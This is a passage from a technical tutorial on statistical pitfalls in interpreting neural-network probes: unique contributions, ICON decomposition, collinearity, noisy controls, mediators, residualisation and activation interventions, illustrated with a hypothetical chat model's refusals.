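They then used ridge regression to predict all 768 numbers in the activation from all the features together. On held-out slices, they calculated the unexplained variance, which is 1 − R². Finally, they removed one set of features, chose a new ridge penalty, fitted the model again and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose:

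contribution of speaker = unexplained variance without speaker − unexplained variance with all sets

This equals R² with all sets minus R² without speaker, so it is again a unique contribution, but with the activation as the outcome. Without the ridge penalty, it would be the squared semipartial correlation for a block of features, averaged over the numbers in the activation.

Decoding accuracy was higher for the speaker (94.5%) than for the speech sound (70.3%), but the features' unique contributions gave a different ranking. In both the basic wav2vec2 model and a version trained further to transcribe speech, removing the speaker labels raised the unexplained variance less than removing either phonetics or acoustics. In the upper layers of a version trained further to identify speakers, removing the speaker labels raised it more than removing either of the others, and the remaining features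 explained almost nothing.

The speaker and acoustic features may still explain some of the same variance, which would count towards neither set's unique contribution. Shen and colleagues checked for overlap by predicting the speaker from the acoustic features of a slice, and were right only 6% of the time. This is a weak test, because pitch may separate most men from most women even if it is far too crude to identify one reader among more than 200. Both sets could then explain any part of the activation that reflects this difference.

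### Syntax, word identity and the size of a feature set

In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues compared syntax with the lexicon in BERT and two versions of wav2vec2. Removing syntax did some damage in all three models, but less than removing the lexicon. They conclude that the models contain syntactic information beyond what words alone can explain.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, for two reasons. First, fastText vectors are an imperfect substitute for word identity. A linear classifier predicted a word's grammatical category from its fastText vector only 63% of the time, although most words have one common category. Some of the contribution credited to syntax may therefore come from word identity. Second, the syntax set includes the word's position and the length of the sentence. An activation that encoded only the word and its position would also become harder to predict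 without this set, even if the network represented no grammar.

The number of features in a set also affects its contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the 100 fastText numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, the lexicon kept about 57% of its contribution in wav2vec2, and with 10 numbers it kept 29%. They therefore consider it safer to compare the same set across models than different sets within a model. Set size does not explain the low ranking of speaker identity, however, because the speaker set had far more variables than the acoustic set and still contributed less.

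Removing a set of features also makes the regression smaller, which might change the fit by itself. Shen and colleagues tested this by shuffling a set among the slices instead of removing it, and the unexplained variance was almost the same.

### ICON

A feature's unique contribution leaves out the variance it shares with other features, so a feature that the network relies on can score close to zero if it is strongly correlated with others. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, avoid this by giving the shared variance to one of the features. They designed ICON to check medical networks for shortcuts, such as recognising skin cancer by the ruler in the photograph. Like an encoding probe, ICON predicts activations from features, but it also includes the label that the network was trained to predict.

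ICON first uses partial least squares to find a weighted sum of the features and a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation that have the highest possible covariance. It subtracts this pair from both sides and repeats the search until a new pair would account for less than 1% of the squared covariances between features and activation.

The second step divides the variance of each weighted sum of activations among the original features. It allocates the variance to one feature at a time, in order of the size of their weights, largest first, so the feature with the largest weight also gets the variance it shares with the others. ICON adds up each feature's shares over all the pairs and reports the remaining variance as unexplained. The shares and the unexplained part sum to 1 in every layer.

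In the refusal example, the outcome is a single number, so there is only one pair, and each feature's weight is proportional to its correlation with refusal. Harm has the higher correlation, so it enters first and gets all the shared variance. The same happens in the third chat model, where it is correct because refusal depends only on harm.

### A simulation with known importances

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on small artificial images, where they knew what influenced each one. They created 100 features, of which 15 affected the images. Another 60 were distractors, which had no effect but each had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15. They defined a feature's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that resulted from changing that feature in the image-generating program. For each of 90 networks, they gave every method the same 500 images and 30 of the features.

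They measured the error on a scale from 0 (all importances correct) to 1 (complete disagreement).

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| First of two hidden layers tested | 0.34 | 0.52 (R² of each feature alone) |
| Second hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (unique contribution) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (unique contribution) |

(Rane and colleagues call the unique contribution "partial R²", but they calculate it as the drop in R² when they remove a feature, which is the squared semipartial.)

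ICON was also the least affected by distractors. As the correlation between a distractor and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the distractor's score grew by a factor of at least 8 with a linear probe, but at most 1.2 with ICON.

### How much depends on favouring the strongest feature

The simulation suited ICON's allocation rule because the 15 real causes were independent of each other and every distractor was a weaker copy of one of them. Whenever the set contained both a cause and its distractor, the cause was therefore stronger, and the rule correctly assigned it the variance they shared.

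The rule can fail when a feature overlaps with several real causes. Suppose a fourth chat model's tendency to refuse is the equally weighted sum of two uncorrelated scores, one for harm and one for sexual content. A third score, for offensiveness, has no influence on refusal but correlates at 0.6 with each of the other two. Its correlation with refusal is then (0.6 + 0.6) / √2 = 0.85, compared with 0.71 for each real cause. ICON would enter offensiveness first and give it 72% of the variance, leaving 28% for the two causes together. The unique contributions would be 0 for offensiveness and 0.22 for each cause, which would at least identify the right features.

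The simulation also suggests that much of ICON's advantage had little to do with shared variance. Even for features that correlated with nothing, unique contributions assigned 3 to 7 times as much importance as ICON did. These features have no shared variance to allocate, so the difference probably comes from noise. With 500 images, irrelevant features correlate slightly with the activations by chance, and ICON discards most of these weak relationships when it stops looking for new pairs. Consistent with this, when Rane and colleagues used 5,000 images, unique contributions became about as accurate as ICON in the second hidden layer. At the output, where there is only one number to predict, ICON had no advantage even with 500 images. None of the other methods combined latent pairs with a different allocation rule, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two steps.

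### An artifact that the network never learned

Rane and colleagues also trained networks to classify photographs of skin conditions, and pasted the round border of a microscope lens into some of the melanoma images. They trained one network only on images without the border, then tested it on sets of images with the border on a growing share of the melanomas, which raised the correlation between border and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe assigned up to 12% of the total importance to the border, although the network could not have learned to use it. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers.

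This improves on a simple probe, but a measure of unique contributions might have done equally well, and Rane and colleagues didn't include one in this test. If a network doesn't respond to the border, the border explains nothing beyond what the diagnosis already explains.

The allocation rule is more likely to cause the opposite error. If a network uses the border, but its activations correlate slightly more with melanoma, ICON gives nearly all the shared variance to melanoma and the shortcut may go unnoticed. Rane and colleagues showed that ICON's score for the border at the output rises from about 0 to 43% as networks are trained with more bordered melanomas. But border and melanoma correlated at only 0.30 in the images used for that test, so it doesn't show whether ICON would detect a shortcut when the overlap is large.

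Two applications to brain scans included checks that didn't rely on the allocation rule. In one, a network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. When Rane and colleagues trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance, which supports ICON's result.

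The other network predicted a person's age. After age, a linear probe ranked employment status highest, with a score of 0.36, presumably because retired people are older. ICON gave employment status a score of zero. Rane and colleagues then removed the part of both the network's prediction and employment status that age and seven other features could explain. The two residuals had no significant correlation. This test works like a partial correlation, except that it uses a flexible nonlinear model to calculate the residuals.

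### What decoding and encoding contributions mean

A decoding contribution is a share of the label's variance, whereas an encoding contribution is a share of the activation's variance. For a single number in the activation, both depend on the same partial correlation between that number and the label:

decoding gain = partial² × (1 − R² of the label from the controls)

encoding gain = partial² × (1 − R² of the activation from the controls)

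Suppose the squared partial correlation is 0.30, and the controls explain 90% of the label's variance but only 20% of the activation's. The decoding gain is then 0.03 and the encoding gain is 0.24. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the controls leave 10% of the label's variance unexplained, compared with 80% of the activation's.

The two measures can differ much more when the activation has many numbers. A decoding probe's R² depends only on the combination of numbers that best predicts the label, while an encoding probe's R² averages over all the numbers. If an activation has 1,000 uncorrelated numbers of equal variance and one of them is identical to the label, a decoding probe has an R² of 1, but the label explains only 0.1% of the activation's variance.

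Shen and colleagues observed this kind of divergence. In the upper layers of the model trained to identify speakers, a decoding probe could still recognise speech sounds better than chance, but removing phonetic features hardly affected the encoding probe. The same was true of speaker identity in the model trained to transcribe speech.

An encoding contribution also depends on the scale at which the network stores a feature. If the number that matches the label were 30 times as large, its variance would be 900 times as large, and the label would explain 47% of the activation's variance instead of 0.1%. The decoding R² would still be 1, and the network's output would stay the same if the next layer's weight on that number were 30 times smaller. Rescaling every number in the activation to the same variance before the analysis, as Rane and colleagues do, can also change the encoding contribution.

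A small encoding contribution is therefore not evidence that the network ignores a feature. The simulated images, for which the true importances are known, provide an example. In the first hidden layer tested, image features unrelated to the label the network was learning to predict accounted for between 72% and 84% of the importance. At the output, they accounted for only 1–2%. In one group of networks, the share of one feature rose from 6% in that earlier layer to 34% at the output.

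Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a feature through several layers. In the skin-cancer networks, the microscope border was present in the early layers whether or not the network had seen it in training. Its share stayed large through to the output only in the network that had learned to use the border.

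## When a unique contribution cannot be identified

With more messages, the developer could estimate the correlations between harm, tone and refusal more accurately. But she could not answer some questions even if she knew those correlations exactly.

A quantity is identifiable if only one value is compatible with the distribution of the available data and the stated assumptions. We can test this by imagining an unlimited supply of messages of the same kind, which removes sampling error. If two different values still fit everything the developer could observe, the quantity isn't identifiable.

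An imprecise estimate, unlike an unidentified one, can be fixed with more data of the same kind. When two scores correlate at 0.99, the developer needs about 50 times as many messages as with uncorrelated scores for the same precision. Collecting them is expensive but possible. When the correlation is exactly 1, no number of messages is enough. *Unraveling Residualization* (García García, Salmerón Gómez and García García, 2024) calls the first case near multicollinearity, where the regression has a unique but unstable solution, and the second exact multicollinearity, where it has no unique solution.

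Whether a unique contribution can be identified also depends on what the developer claims. With enough data, she can measure the gain in R² from adding the tone score to the harm score, because that gain is a property of the messages, scores and refusals. The difficulties in this section arise when she treats the gain as a measure of how much refusal depends on rudeness.

### Features that duplicate each other

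Suppose the developer has two probes for harm, and the second score is always exactly twice the first. If the first score alone predicts refusal with a coefficient of 0.6, then any coefficients a and b for the two scores predict it equally well as long as

a + 2b = 0.6

The pairs (0.6, 0), (0, 0.3) and (−1.4, 1) all make the same prediction for every message.

The first score predicts the second perfectly, so adding either score to the other raises R² by zero. The semipartial correlation is undefined, because the residual from predicting the second score with the first is zero for every message, and the formula gives 0/0. Harm can still be relevant to refusal despite the two zero gains, since dropping both scores would remove everything they explain.

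Ridge regression returns a single answer, but the penalty determines the split. With a very small penalty, it gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is a = 0.12 and b = 0.24. The second score then supplies 80% of the prediction because its numbers are larger. If the developer first rescales both scores to the same standard deviation, each supplies half.

The data still determine what the two scores explain together. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) applies this idea to feature selection methods. Suppose a method selects one feature in place of another that influences the outcome. The paper counts this as a full error if the two features are uncorrelated, and the error shrinks to zero as their correlation approaches perfect.

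Exact collinearity is harder to notice when a feature is a sum of several others. In the speech study by Shen and colleagues, the speaker set had a yes-or-no variable for each reader. If they had added a variable for whether the reader was a woman, it would have equalled the sum of the variables for the female readers. Its unique contribution would have been exactly zero, even if the network's activations differed greatly between men and women.

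Researchers can also run into this problem when they define one feature in terms of another. Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, studied how the duration of a spoken word depends on its predictability from the words before it (F) and the words after it (B), both measured as log probabilities. In one of their models, they used F and the difference B − F. They point out that this model fits exactly as well as one with F and B, although the coefficients differ. If a and b are the coefficients in the first model, then

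aF + b(B − F) = (a − b)F + bB

With invented values of −1 for a and −3 for b, the coefficient of F is −1 in the first model and +2 in the second. Predictability from the preceding words would appear to shorten a word in the first model and lengthen it in the second. The unique contribution of F can differ too, because removing F leaves B − F in the first model and B in the second. Each model has a unique solution, but a model with F, B and B − F would not. A feature's unique contribution therefore always depends on exactly how the other features are defined.

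### Combinations that never occur

Part of the question can remain unanswered even when two features are far from collinear. Suppose the developer's messages fall into three groups of equal size, with the following average log-odds of refusal.

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −3 | −2 |
| Harmful | no messages | 2 |

A model that adds the effects of harm and rudeness fits these averages exactly. Rudeness adds 1 and harm adds 4, so the model predicts 1 for messages that are harmful but polite. But the chat model may respond to harm only when the message is also rude, in which case the missing average would be −3. A regression that allows for this interaction has four coefficients, and the three averages can't determine all of them. The effect of harm is identifiable among rude messages but not among polite ones.

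The usual diagnostics give no warning here. Harm and rudeness correlate at only 0.5 in these data, so the VIF is 1.33.

Experimental psychologists have run into the same limit. People are less distracted by conflicting information just after another conflicting trial, an effect called conflict adaptation. Some researchers have used multiple regression to separate this effect from the effects of repeating a stimulus or response. Schmidt, De Schryver and Weissman (2014) found that this approach misses certain repetition effects, which typically can't be added to the model because the experiment has too few degrees of freedom. For example, an experiment with ten kinds of trial yields ten averages, which can determine at most ten coefficients, however many trials each participant completes.

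Missing combinations of features are easier to overlook when a feature has continuous scores. Suppose all harmless messages have rudeness scores between 0 and 5, and all harmful ones have scores between 5 and 10. No harmful message is exactly as rude as a harmless one, so any estimate of what harm adds depends on the assumed shape of the effect of rudeness. If refusal depends only on rudeness but rises along an S-shaped curve that is steepest around 5, a regression with a straight line for rudeness will estimate a positive effect of harm even though harm has none.

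In the second image dataset of Nicolson and colleagues, only triangles were red, so the dataset couldn't show how the network would respond to a red square.

### Features left out of the set

A feature can also owe its whole unique contribution to another feature that the researcher didn't measure. In the original refusal example, rude tone has a partial correlation of 0.140 with refusal after controlling for harm. Suppose the chat model actually responds to threats, which the developer hasn't measured. Among equally harmful messages, threats correlate at 0.40 with rude tone and at 0.35 with refusal. Then tone and refusal would correlate at

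0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14

even if tone had no influence at all. If the developer measured threats and controlled for them as well, tone's partial correlation would fall to zero.

The developer can't tell from the harm and tone scores whether such a feature exists, but can calculate how strong its correlations would have to be. To account for harm's partial correlation of 0.404 in the same way, a hidden feature would need correlations of about 0.64 with both harm and refusal after controlling for tone. That is much less plausible than correlations of 0.40 and 0.35, so the finding for harm is less vulnerable than the finding for tone.

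The developer might try to rule out hidden features by controlling for the entire activation. This doesn't work, because the activation predicts every linear probe score perfectly and leaves a residual of zero. She therefore has to choose a limited set of controls, and the quality of her result depends on that choice.

### Noisy controls

Even the right control can fail if the developer measures it badly. Suppose a fifth chat model's tendency to refuse depends only on harm, and the two correlate at 0.7. Rude tone correlates with harm at 0.8. The developer measures tone perfectly, but her harm probe has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in its score reflects harm and the rest is unrelated noise.

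Tone's correlation with refusal is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The noise multiplies each of harm's correlations by √0.7 = 0.837, so the harm score correlates at 0.586 with refusal and at 0.669 with tone. The partial correlation of tone with refusal, controlling for the harm score, is

(0.56 − 0.586 × 0.669) / √((1 − 0.586²) × (1 − 0.669²)) = 0.28

With 500 messages, t is about 6.5, so the developer would be very confident that rudeness matters independently of harm. She would be wrong, because controlling for a noisy harm score removes only part of harm's influence, and the regression attributes some of the rest to tone.

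| Reliability of the harm score | Partial correlation of tone | t with 500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 9.5 |

More data only strengthens the false conclusion. At a reliability of 0.7, t is 2.9 with 100 messages and 20.5 with 5,000.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather but are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49, and it fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. When they Instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a partial correlation of 0.33 remained. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious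 partial correlation in 92% of the runs.

They also calculated how often a test with a nominal 5% error rate gives a false positive in less extreme conditions. In the table, the feature and the outcome each have the listed correlation with the control, and the feature and the control are equally reliable.

| Observations | Correlation | False positives at reliability 0.8 | False positives at reliability 0.4 |
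|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

Large samples make even weak overlap dangerous, and probing studies often have thousands of inputs. (False positives become rare again when reliability is close to zero, because such noisy measurements hardly correlate with anything.)

Noise can also make one feature look like two. If two probes measured the same feature perfectly, their scores would be exactly collinear and the regression would have no unique solution. Noise in each score gives the regression a unique solution, and both coefficients may be significant because each score contains information about the feature that the other lacks. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that this happens more than 65% of the time with 300 observations, reliabilities of 0.8 and a feature that correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. Significant coefficients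 for both harm and tone therefore don't show that a network distinguishes them, because both probes could be noisy measures of a single feature, such as how unacceptable a message is.

### Correcting for noise

If the developer knows the reliability of her harm score, she can correct for measurement error by dividing harm's correlations by the square root of the reliability. In the example, this restores the true values of 0.7 and 0.8, and tone's partial correlation falls to zero. But if she assumes a reliability of 0.8, the corrected partial correlation is 0.14, and if she assumes 0.6, it is −0.28. With one score per feature, the data don't determine which reliability is correct. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible reliabilities and reporting how the conclusion changes.

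With several measurements of each feature, researchers can use one structural equation model to estimate how reliable the measurements are and how the underlying features are related. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires that share three traits, including extraversion. In ordinary regressions, both versions of the same trait often seemed to contribute separately to everyday behaviours such as borrowing money, but in the structural equation models they almost never did.

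The developer could estimate a probe's reliability by training two versions on separate halves of the training data and correlating their scores on new messages. This would capture noise from the choice of training examples but miss errors that both versions share. For example, if both respond to message length, their agreement will overstate the probe's reliability.

Some work on text already treats scores from language models and classifiers as noisy measurements. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) projects word vectors onto directions for psychological traits, which produces scores that resemble probe scores. It corrects for noise with SIMEX, which adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the scores, records how the coefficient shrinks, and extrapolates back to zero noise. The coefficient for commitment to goals rose from 0.069 to 0.079. This correction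 addresses noise in the feature itself, which usually weakens the feature's own coefficient. Noise in a control is a more serious problem for a claim of unique contribution because it can strengthen the coefficient of a different feature, as in the refusal example.

When features are categories, *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) shows how to correct for a classifier's mistakes if the researcher knows how the true and predicted categories relate. The developer could estimate this relationship from messages with reliable labels, but she would also have to check that the classifier makes similar mistakes on messages the chat model refuses and on those it answers.

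She could also add noise to her harm score and measure how much her result changes. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) runs this kind of test on a method that uses flexible models to remove what the controls predict from both the feature and the outcome. It starts with an estimate of −0.393 using 305 controls, adds noise of known reliability to 286 of them, and measures how far the estimate moves. If a little added noise sharply raised tone's partial correlation, the noise already in the harm score could have inflated that correlation too.

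### Mediators and common effects

Suppose the developer's harm probe is perfect. Refusal correlates at 0.7 with harm and 0.56 with tone, harm and tone correlate at 0.8, and tone's partial correlation is zero. Zero is correct for the fifth chat model, where tone has no influence. But a sixth model could produce the same correlations in a different way. In this model, an early layer represents rude tone, which raises a later layer's estimate of harm, and that estimate determines refusal.

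Here, harm is a mediator, meaning a variable through which another has its effect. Making a message ruder by one standard deviation would raise the tendency to refuse by 0.56 standard deviations, yet tone appears irrelevant when harm is controlled for. The estimate of zero is correct only for tone's influence on refusal other than through harm.

The order of the layers helps in choosing controls. While a network processes a single token, a later layer can't influence an earlier one. A score from layer 20 may therefore mediate the effect of a feature in layer 10, but it can't cause that feature. The causal order is less clear in generated text, because each generated token becomes part of the network's next input. Layer order also doesn't help with two scores from the same layer, since either feature may have influenced the other in earlier layers.

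Controlling for a common effect creates the opposite error. Suppose a chat model apologises both when it refuses and when the user sounds upset, and that upset users get no more refusals than others. The apology score correlates at 0.6 with each, while upset tone and refusal have a correlation of zero. After controlling for apologies, the partial correlation between upset tone and refusal is

(0 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.56

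Upset tone now seems to prevent refusals, with a unique contribution of 0.20. If a reply contains an apology and the user wasn't upset, it's more likely that a refusal caused the apology, so upset tone and refusals become negatively related among replies with the same apology score.

Selecting the data can have the same effect, even without a control variable. Suppose half of all messages are harmful and half are rude, independently of each other, and moderators flag every message that is either. A dataset of flagged messages then contains no polite, harmless messages, so harm and rudeness have a correlation of −0.5 in that dataset. If the developer collected her messages this way, part of the relationship between her features would come from the moderators' selection.

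### Whether the residual still measures the feature

The remaining problem concerns the name of the feature. When the developer removes harm from the rude-tone score, the result is another linear probe score, with the direction

w(tone) − 0.7 × w(harm)

where each w is the probe's weights, rescaled so that its scores have a standard deviation of 1. She has in effect built a new probe, and it may not measure rudeness. Messages that are much ruder than their harmfulness would suggest could mostly be banter between friends, for example. A high residual would then indicate banter.

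*The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) calls this the most important and least appreciated danger of controlling for correlated variables. A score and its residual correlate at √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the score and the control. This is 0.995 when r is 0.10, 0.87 when r is 0.50 and 0.44 when r is 0.90. The article prints 0.316 for the last value, apparently because it omits the square. The residual is also less reliable than the score, because controlling removes mostly real variation and leaves the noise. If the score and the control both have a reliability of 0.80, the residual's reliability is 0.73 when r is 0.50 and 0.54 when r is 0.75.

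Lynam and colleagues used questionnaires from 696 prison inmates to test how much a scale's meaning can change when a correlated scale is statistically removed from it. One questionnaire, which 332 of the men completed, has separate scales for reactive aggression, a response to provocation, and proactive aggression, which serves some aim. The two scales correlated at 0.80. They used each scale to predict 14 other measures, such as fearlessness and impulsivity, and compared the two sets of coefficients. On an index where 1 means identical, the similarity between the sets was 0.98 for the original scales and 0.02 after the variance each scale shared with the other was removed.

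The residual of the proactive scale had a similarity of only 0.41 with the original scale. The original scale's relationship with coldheartedness was close to zero, but the residual's was significant. Lynam and colleagues conclude that the two measure different constructs. The change was smaller for a psychopathy questionnaire with two overlapping scales, where the similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.53.

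The aggression scales had reliabilities of 0.89, which implies a reliability of about 0.69 for the residuals, so these results don't mean that the residuals were mostly noise. The residual of proactive aggression may be a good measure of whatever distinguishes it from reactive aggression, but it would be a mistake to attribute the residual's correlations to proactive aggression as a whole.

### Residualising before a regression

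Some researchers residualise one feature before putting it in a regression, hoping to solve collinearity. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, show that this doesn't change the result for the residualised feature. In a small dataset of ten people reading seven sentences, they predicted reading time in seconds from sentence length and the number of new arguments (the people or things a verb refers to) that each sentence introduced. Longer sentences tended to introduce more new arguments, with a correlation of 0.70.

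| Model | Coefficient for words (t) | Coefficient for new arguments (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Each property alone | 0.437 (4.86) | 1.512 (3.17) |
| Both properties | 0.317 (2.88) | 0.664 (1.57) |
| Both, with the number of words residualised | 0.317 (2.88) | 1.512 (4.96) |

The result for words is the same in the last two rows, because an ordinary regression already bases each property's coefficient only on what the other can't explain. The coefficient for new arguments returns to the value it had on its own, with a larger t, because all the shared variance is now assigned to new arguments. The analysis controlled only for the part of sentence length that was unrelated to new arguments, although a reader might think it had controlled for all of it. Residualising both properties doesn't help either, since the two residuals correlate at −0.70.

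Wurm and Fisicaro also object to treating the residual as a purified version of the original variable. They cite Breaugh, who found that taller basketball players get more rebounds, but not after controlling for weight. It is unclear what height without weight would mean for a real player. We also can't learn from the regression whether height would matter if height and weight were unrelated.

García García and colleagues defend residualising against similar criticism. They accept that the coefficient of the residualised feature keeps its value, but argue that it should now be interpreted as the effect of the part of that feature that is unrelated to the others. In their view, this lets the model answer a different question. García, Salmerón and colleagues (2019) had already presented the method in *Residualization* as a way to isolate a variable's effect without dropping a correlated one.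 García García and colleagues add that researchers should use it only if the residual has a clear interpretation.

Their example is a model of interest rates with long-, medium- and short-term components. They chose a setting that made the medium- and short-term components correlate at −0.99, and fitted the model to American rates on four dates. The long-term component was negative on three of those dates, which makes no economic sense. After they residualised the medium-term component, the long-term component was positive on all four.

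The two models make the same predictions, so the data give no basis for choosing between them, and the more sensible coefficients aren't evidence that residualising recovered missing information. Those coefficients came from the decision to give the shared variance to the short-term component, which is the same kind of decision as entering one feature first in a sequential analysis. It can be a good decision, but it needs a reason from outside the regression.

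Upadhye and Futrell avoid residualising because it may make a feature harder to interpret. They instead define a measure called conditional pointwise mutual information, which is the log probability of a word given the words on both sides, minus its log probability given only the preceding words. In "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", the measure is positive for "send" because the words after it make it more predictable. The subtraction builds the control into the definition, so we know what the measure means before we use it in a regression.

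The critics and defenders agree on the arithmetic, so the developer needs only an ordinary regression with both scores to find tone's unique contribution. She can use the residual to check whether the feature still measures tone, either by reading the messages with the highest and lowest residuals or by asking people to rate them for rudeness.

### Assumptions and how to check them

The gain in R² measures how much an outcome depends on a feature, beyond the other features, only if the following assumptions hold. The developer can check some of them in her data, but checking the others requires outside knowledge or new measurements.

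| Assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| No feature is an exact linear combination of the others | Predict each feature from all the others. An R² of 1 means the coefficients have no unique solution. |
| The data include the combinations of features that the claim covers | Tabulate or plot the features together and look for empty regions. Restrict the claim to the regions with data. |
| The model has the right shape, including any curves and interactions | Compare held-out predictions with those of a more flexible model. This works only where there are data. |
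| No feature outside the set influences both the feature and the outcome | The data can't confirm this. Add plausible competitors, and calculate how strong a hidden feature would have to be to explain the result. |
| The controls contain no noise, or noise of a known size | Measure each control more than once, for example with separately trained probes. Repeat the analysis with a range of reliabilities. |
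| No control is an effect of the feature or the outcome | Use the order of layers and tokens, and what is known about how the features arise. Correlations alone can't settle this. |
| The selection of inputs doesn't depend on the features or the outcome in a way that distorts their relationship | Find out how the inputs entered the dataset, and repeat the analysis on an unfiltered sample. |
| The residual still measures the named feature | Compare the residual with new ratings of the feature, and read the inputs with extreme values. |

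## What an intervention measures that a correlation does not

The gain in R² from adding the tone score to the harm score measures how much better the developer can predict refusals over a set of messages, but not what the chat model would do if she made a message ruder and changed nothing else. To find that out, she has to change the tone, or the model's representation of it, and run the model again.

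Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that observations establish associations between a model's behaviour and its internal components, while interventions show how an edit changes the behaviour on average over a set of prompts. They also argue that claims about what the model would have done on a particular prompt, under an intervention nobody ran, are largely unverifiable without more controlled data.

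### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a network's activation contains two numbers, A and B, and its output is 2A. A equals B on every input in the dataset. Because the two are exactly collinear, no regression can show that the network ignores B.

But the network also computes an output for activations that no input in the dataset produces. A researcher can take an input with A = B = 1, for which the output is 2, and set B to −1. The output stays at 2. If she sets A to −1 instead, the output becomes −2. From these two extra runs she can tell that the output depends on A and not on B, which she could not learn from any amount of the original kind of data.

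This works because she can change B without changing A. Doing that is the main difficulty in a real network, and the main interventions approach it differently.

### Crossing the features in the inputs

The simplest approach is to change the text rather than the network. In a factorial design, the developer writes each request in four versions (harmless and polite, harmless and rude, harmful and polite, harmful and rude), so harm and rudeness are uncorrelated in the new dataset.

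Adding messages that are both harmful and polite fills the gap in the earlier example, which had none. The model's refusal rate on them shows whether the effects of harm and rudeness add together, or whether harm matters only when the message is also rude.

The design holds fixed whatever the writer keeps the same, such as topic and length. It measures the total effect of the rewording, including any effect that runs through the model's estimate of harm. But an edit may change more than the writer intended.

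*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses crossed features and edited texts to test what probes respond to. A probe's accuracy can't show which features affect its output. Suppose one probe for good service in restaurant reviews outputs 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and a second probe adds 0.5 whenever the food is good. Both rank every review with good service above every review without it, but the second also responds to food.

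Klein trained probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. The test used reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food. Among the Qwen probes statistically tied for the best accuracy, these edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. In a similar test on biographies, swapping the person's gender moved the score of a surgeon-or-nurse probe by 9% to 42% of the gap between the occupations. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had little effect.

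When Klein trained the probes on data without the correlation, the systematic shift almost disappeared for the biographies and shrank for the restaurant reviews, so the probes' training data caused much of the shift. As further evidence, sentiment probes came to respond to words like "I" and "my" when Klein's training sample correlated them with sentiment, even though these words are about equally common in positive and negative reviews in ordinary Amazon data.

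Two language models judged the edits and accepted only 41% of the restaurant pairs, so the accepted pairs may not be typical. The study also used a probe score as its outcome, so it shows what the probes respond to but not what the networks use.

### Ablation, interchange and steering

In the other interventions, the researcher edits an activation partway through a run, and the later layers compute the output from the edited version. Let h be the original activation at one layer and token, h̄ the average activation, and u a unit vector that the researcher takes to represent the feature.

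Ablation removes the feature's variation. The researcher measures how far the activation lies from the average along u, and subtracts that amount:

h′ = h − (u · (h − h̄)) u

The intervention gives every input the same value along u and leaves everything orthogonal to u unchanged. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes an ablation test that identifies the internal components behind a probe's score and those behind the network's next token, then removes the components exclusive to each group in turn. If the score and the token depend on separate pathways, the first removal should lower the score without changing the token, and the second should change the token without lowering the score.

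Interchange copies the feature's value from a second input:

h′ = h₁ + (u · (h₂ − h₁)) u

The intervention replaces one value in the first activation and leaves the rest unchanged. The new value comes from a real run, but it may never occur naturally alongside the rest of the activation. Early work from 2020 used pairs of inputs that differed in only one property.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) gives an example in which gender's effect on a model's prediction depends on the input. The model reads a short biography and predicts whether the person has a six-figure salary. It predicts one for lawyers and not for painters, whatever their gender, but among accountants it is more likely to predict one for men. Replacing the gender value in the model's activation with a value from another biography would change the prediction for an accountant but not for a lawyer.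 A researcher who tested only lawyers would wrongly conclude that the model does not use gender.

Steering adds the same amount to every activation:

h′ = h + αu

Inputs still differ along u by the same amounts, and their components at right angles to u stay fixed. The researcher can estimate how quickly the behaviour changes with α by trying several values.

For a very small α, she can calculate the effect from the gradient, which gives the network's sensitivity to a change in any direction. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the gradient of a model's prediction error lies along a probe's directions, compared with random directions and a control probe. They tracked this measure throughout the training of Pythia-1B, a small language model. For part of speech, the sensitivity peaked early and then declined, even though the probe's performance rose and then levelled off.

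The results of ablation, interchange and steering all depend on the choice of the direction u. If the developer's tone direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction along which the model reads harm, steering by α also moves the harm reading by 0.6α. A change in refusals could then be due entirely to the shift in the harm reading. Similarly, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering with features learned from perfectly correlated concepts tends to change several concepts in the output.

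### Erasing a feature that the network never used

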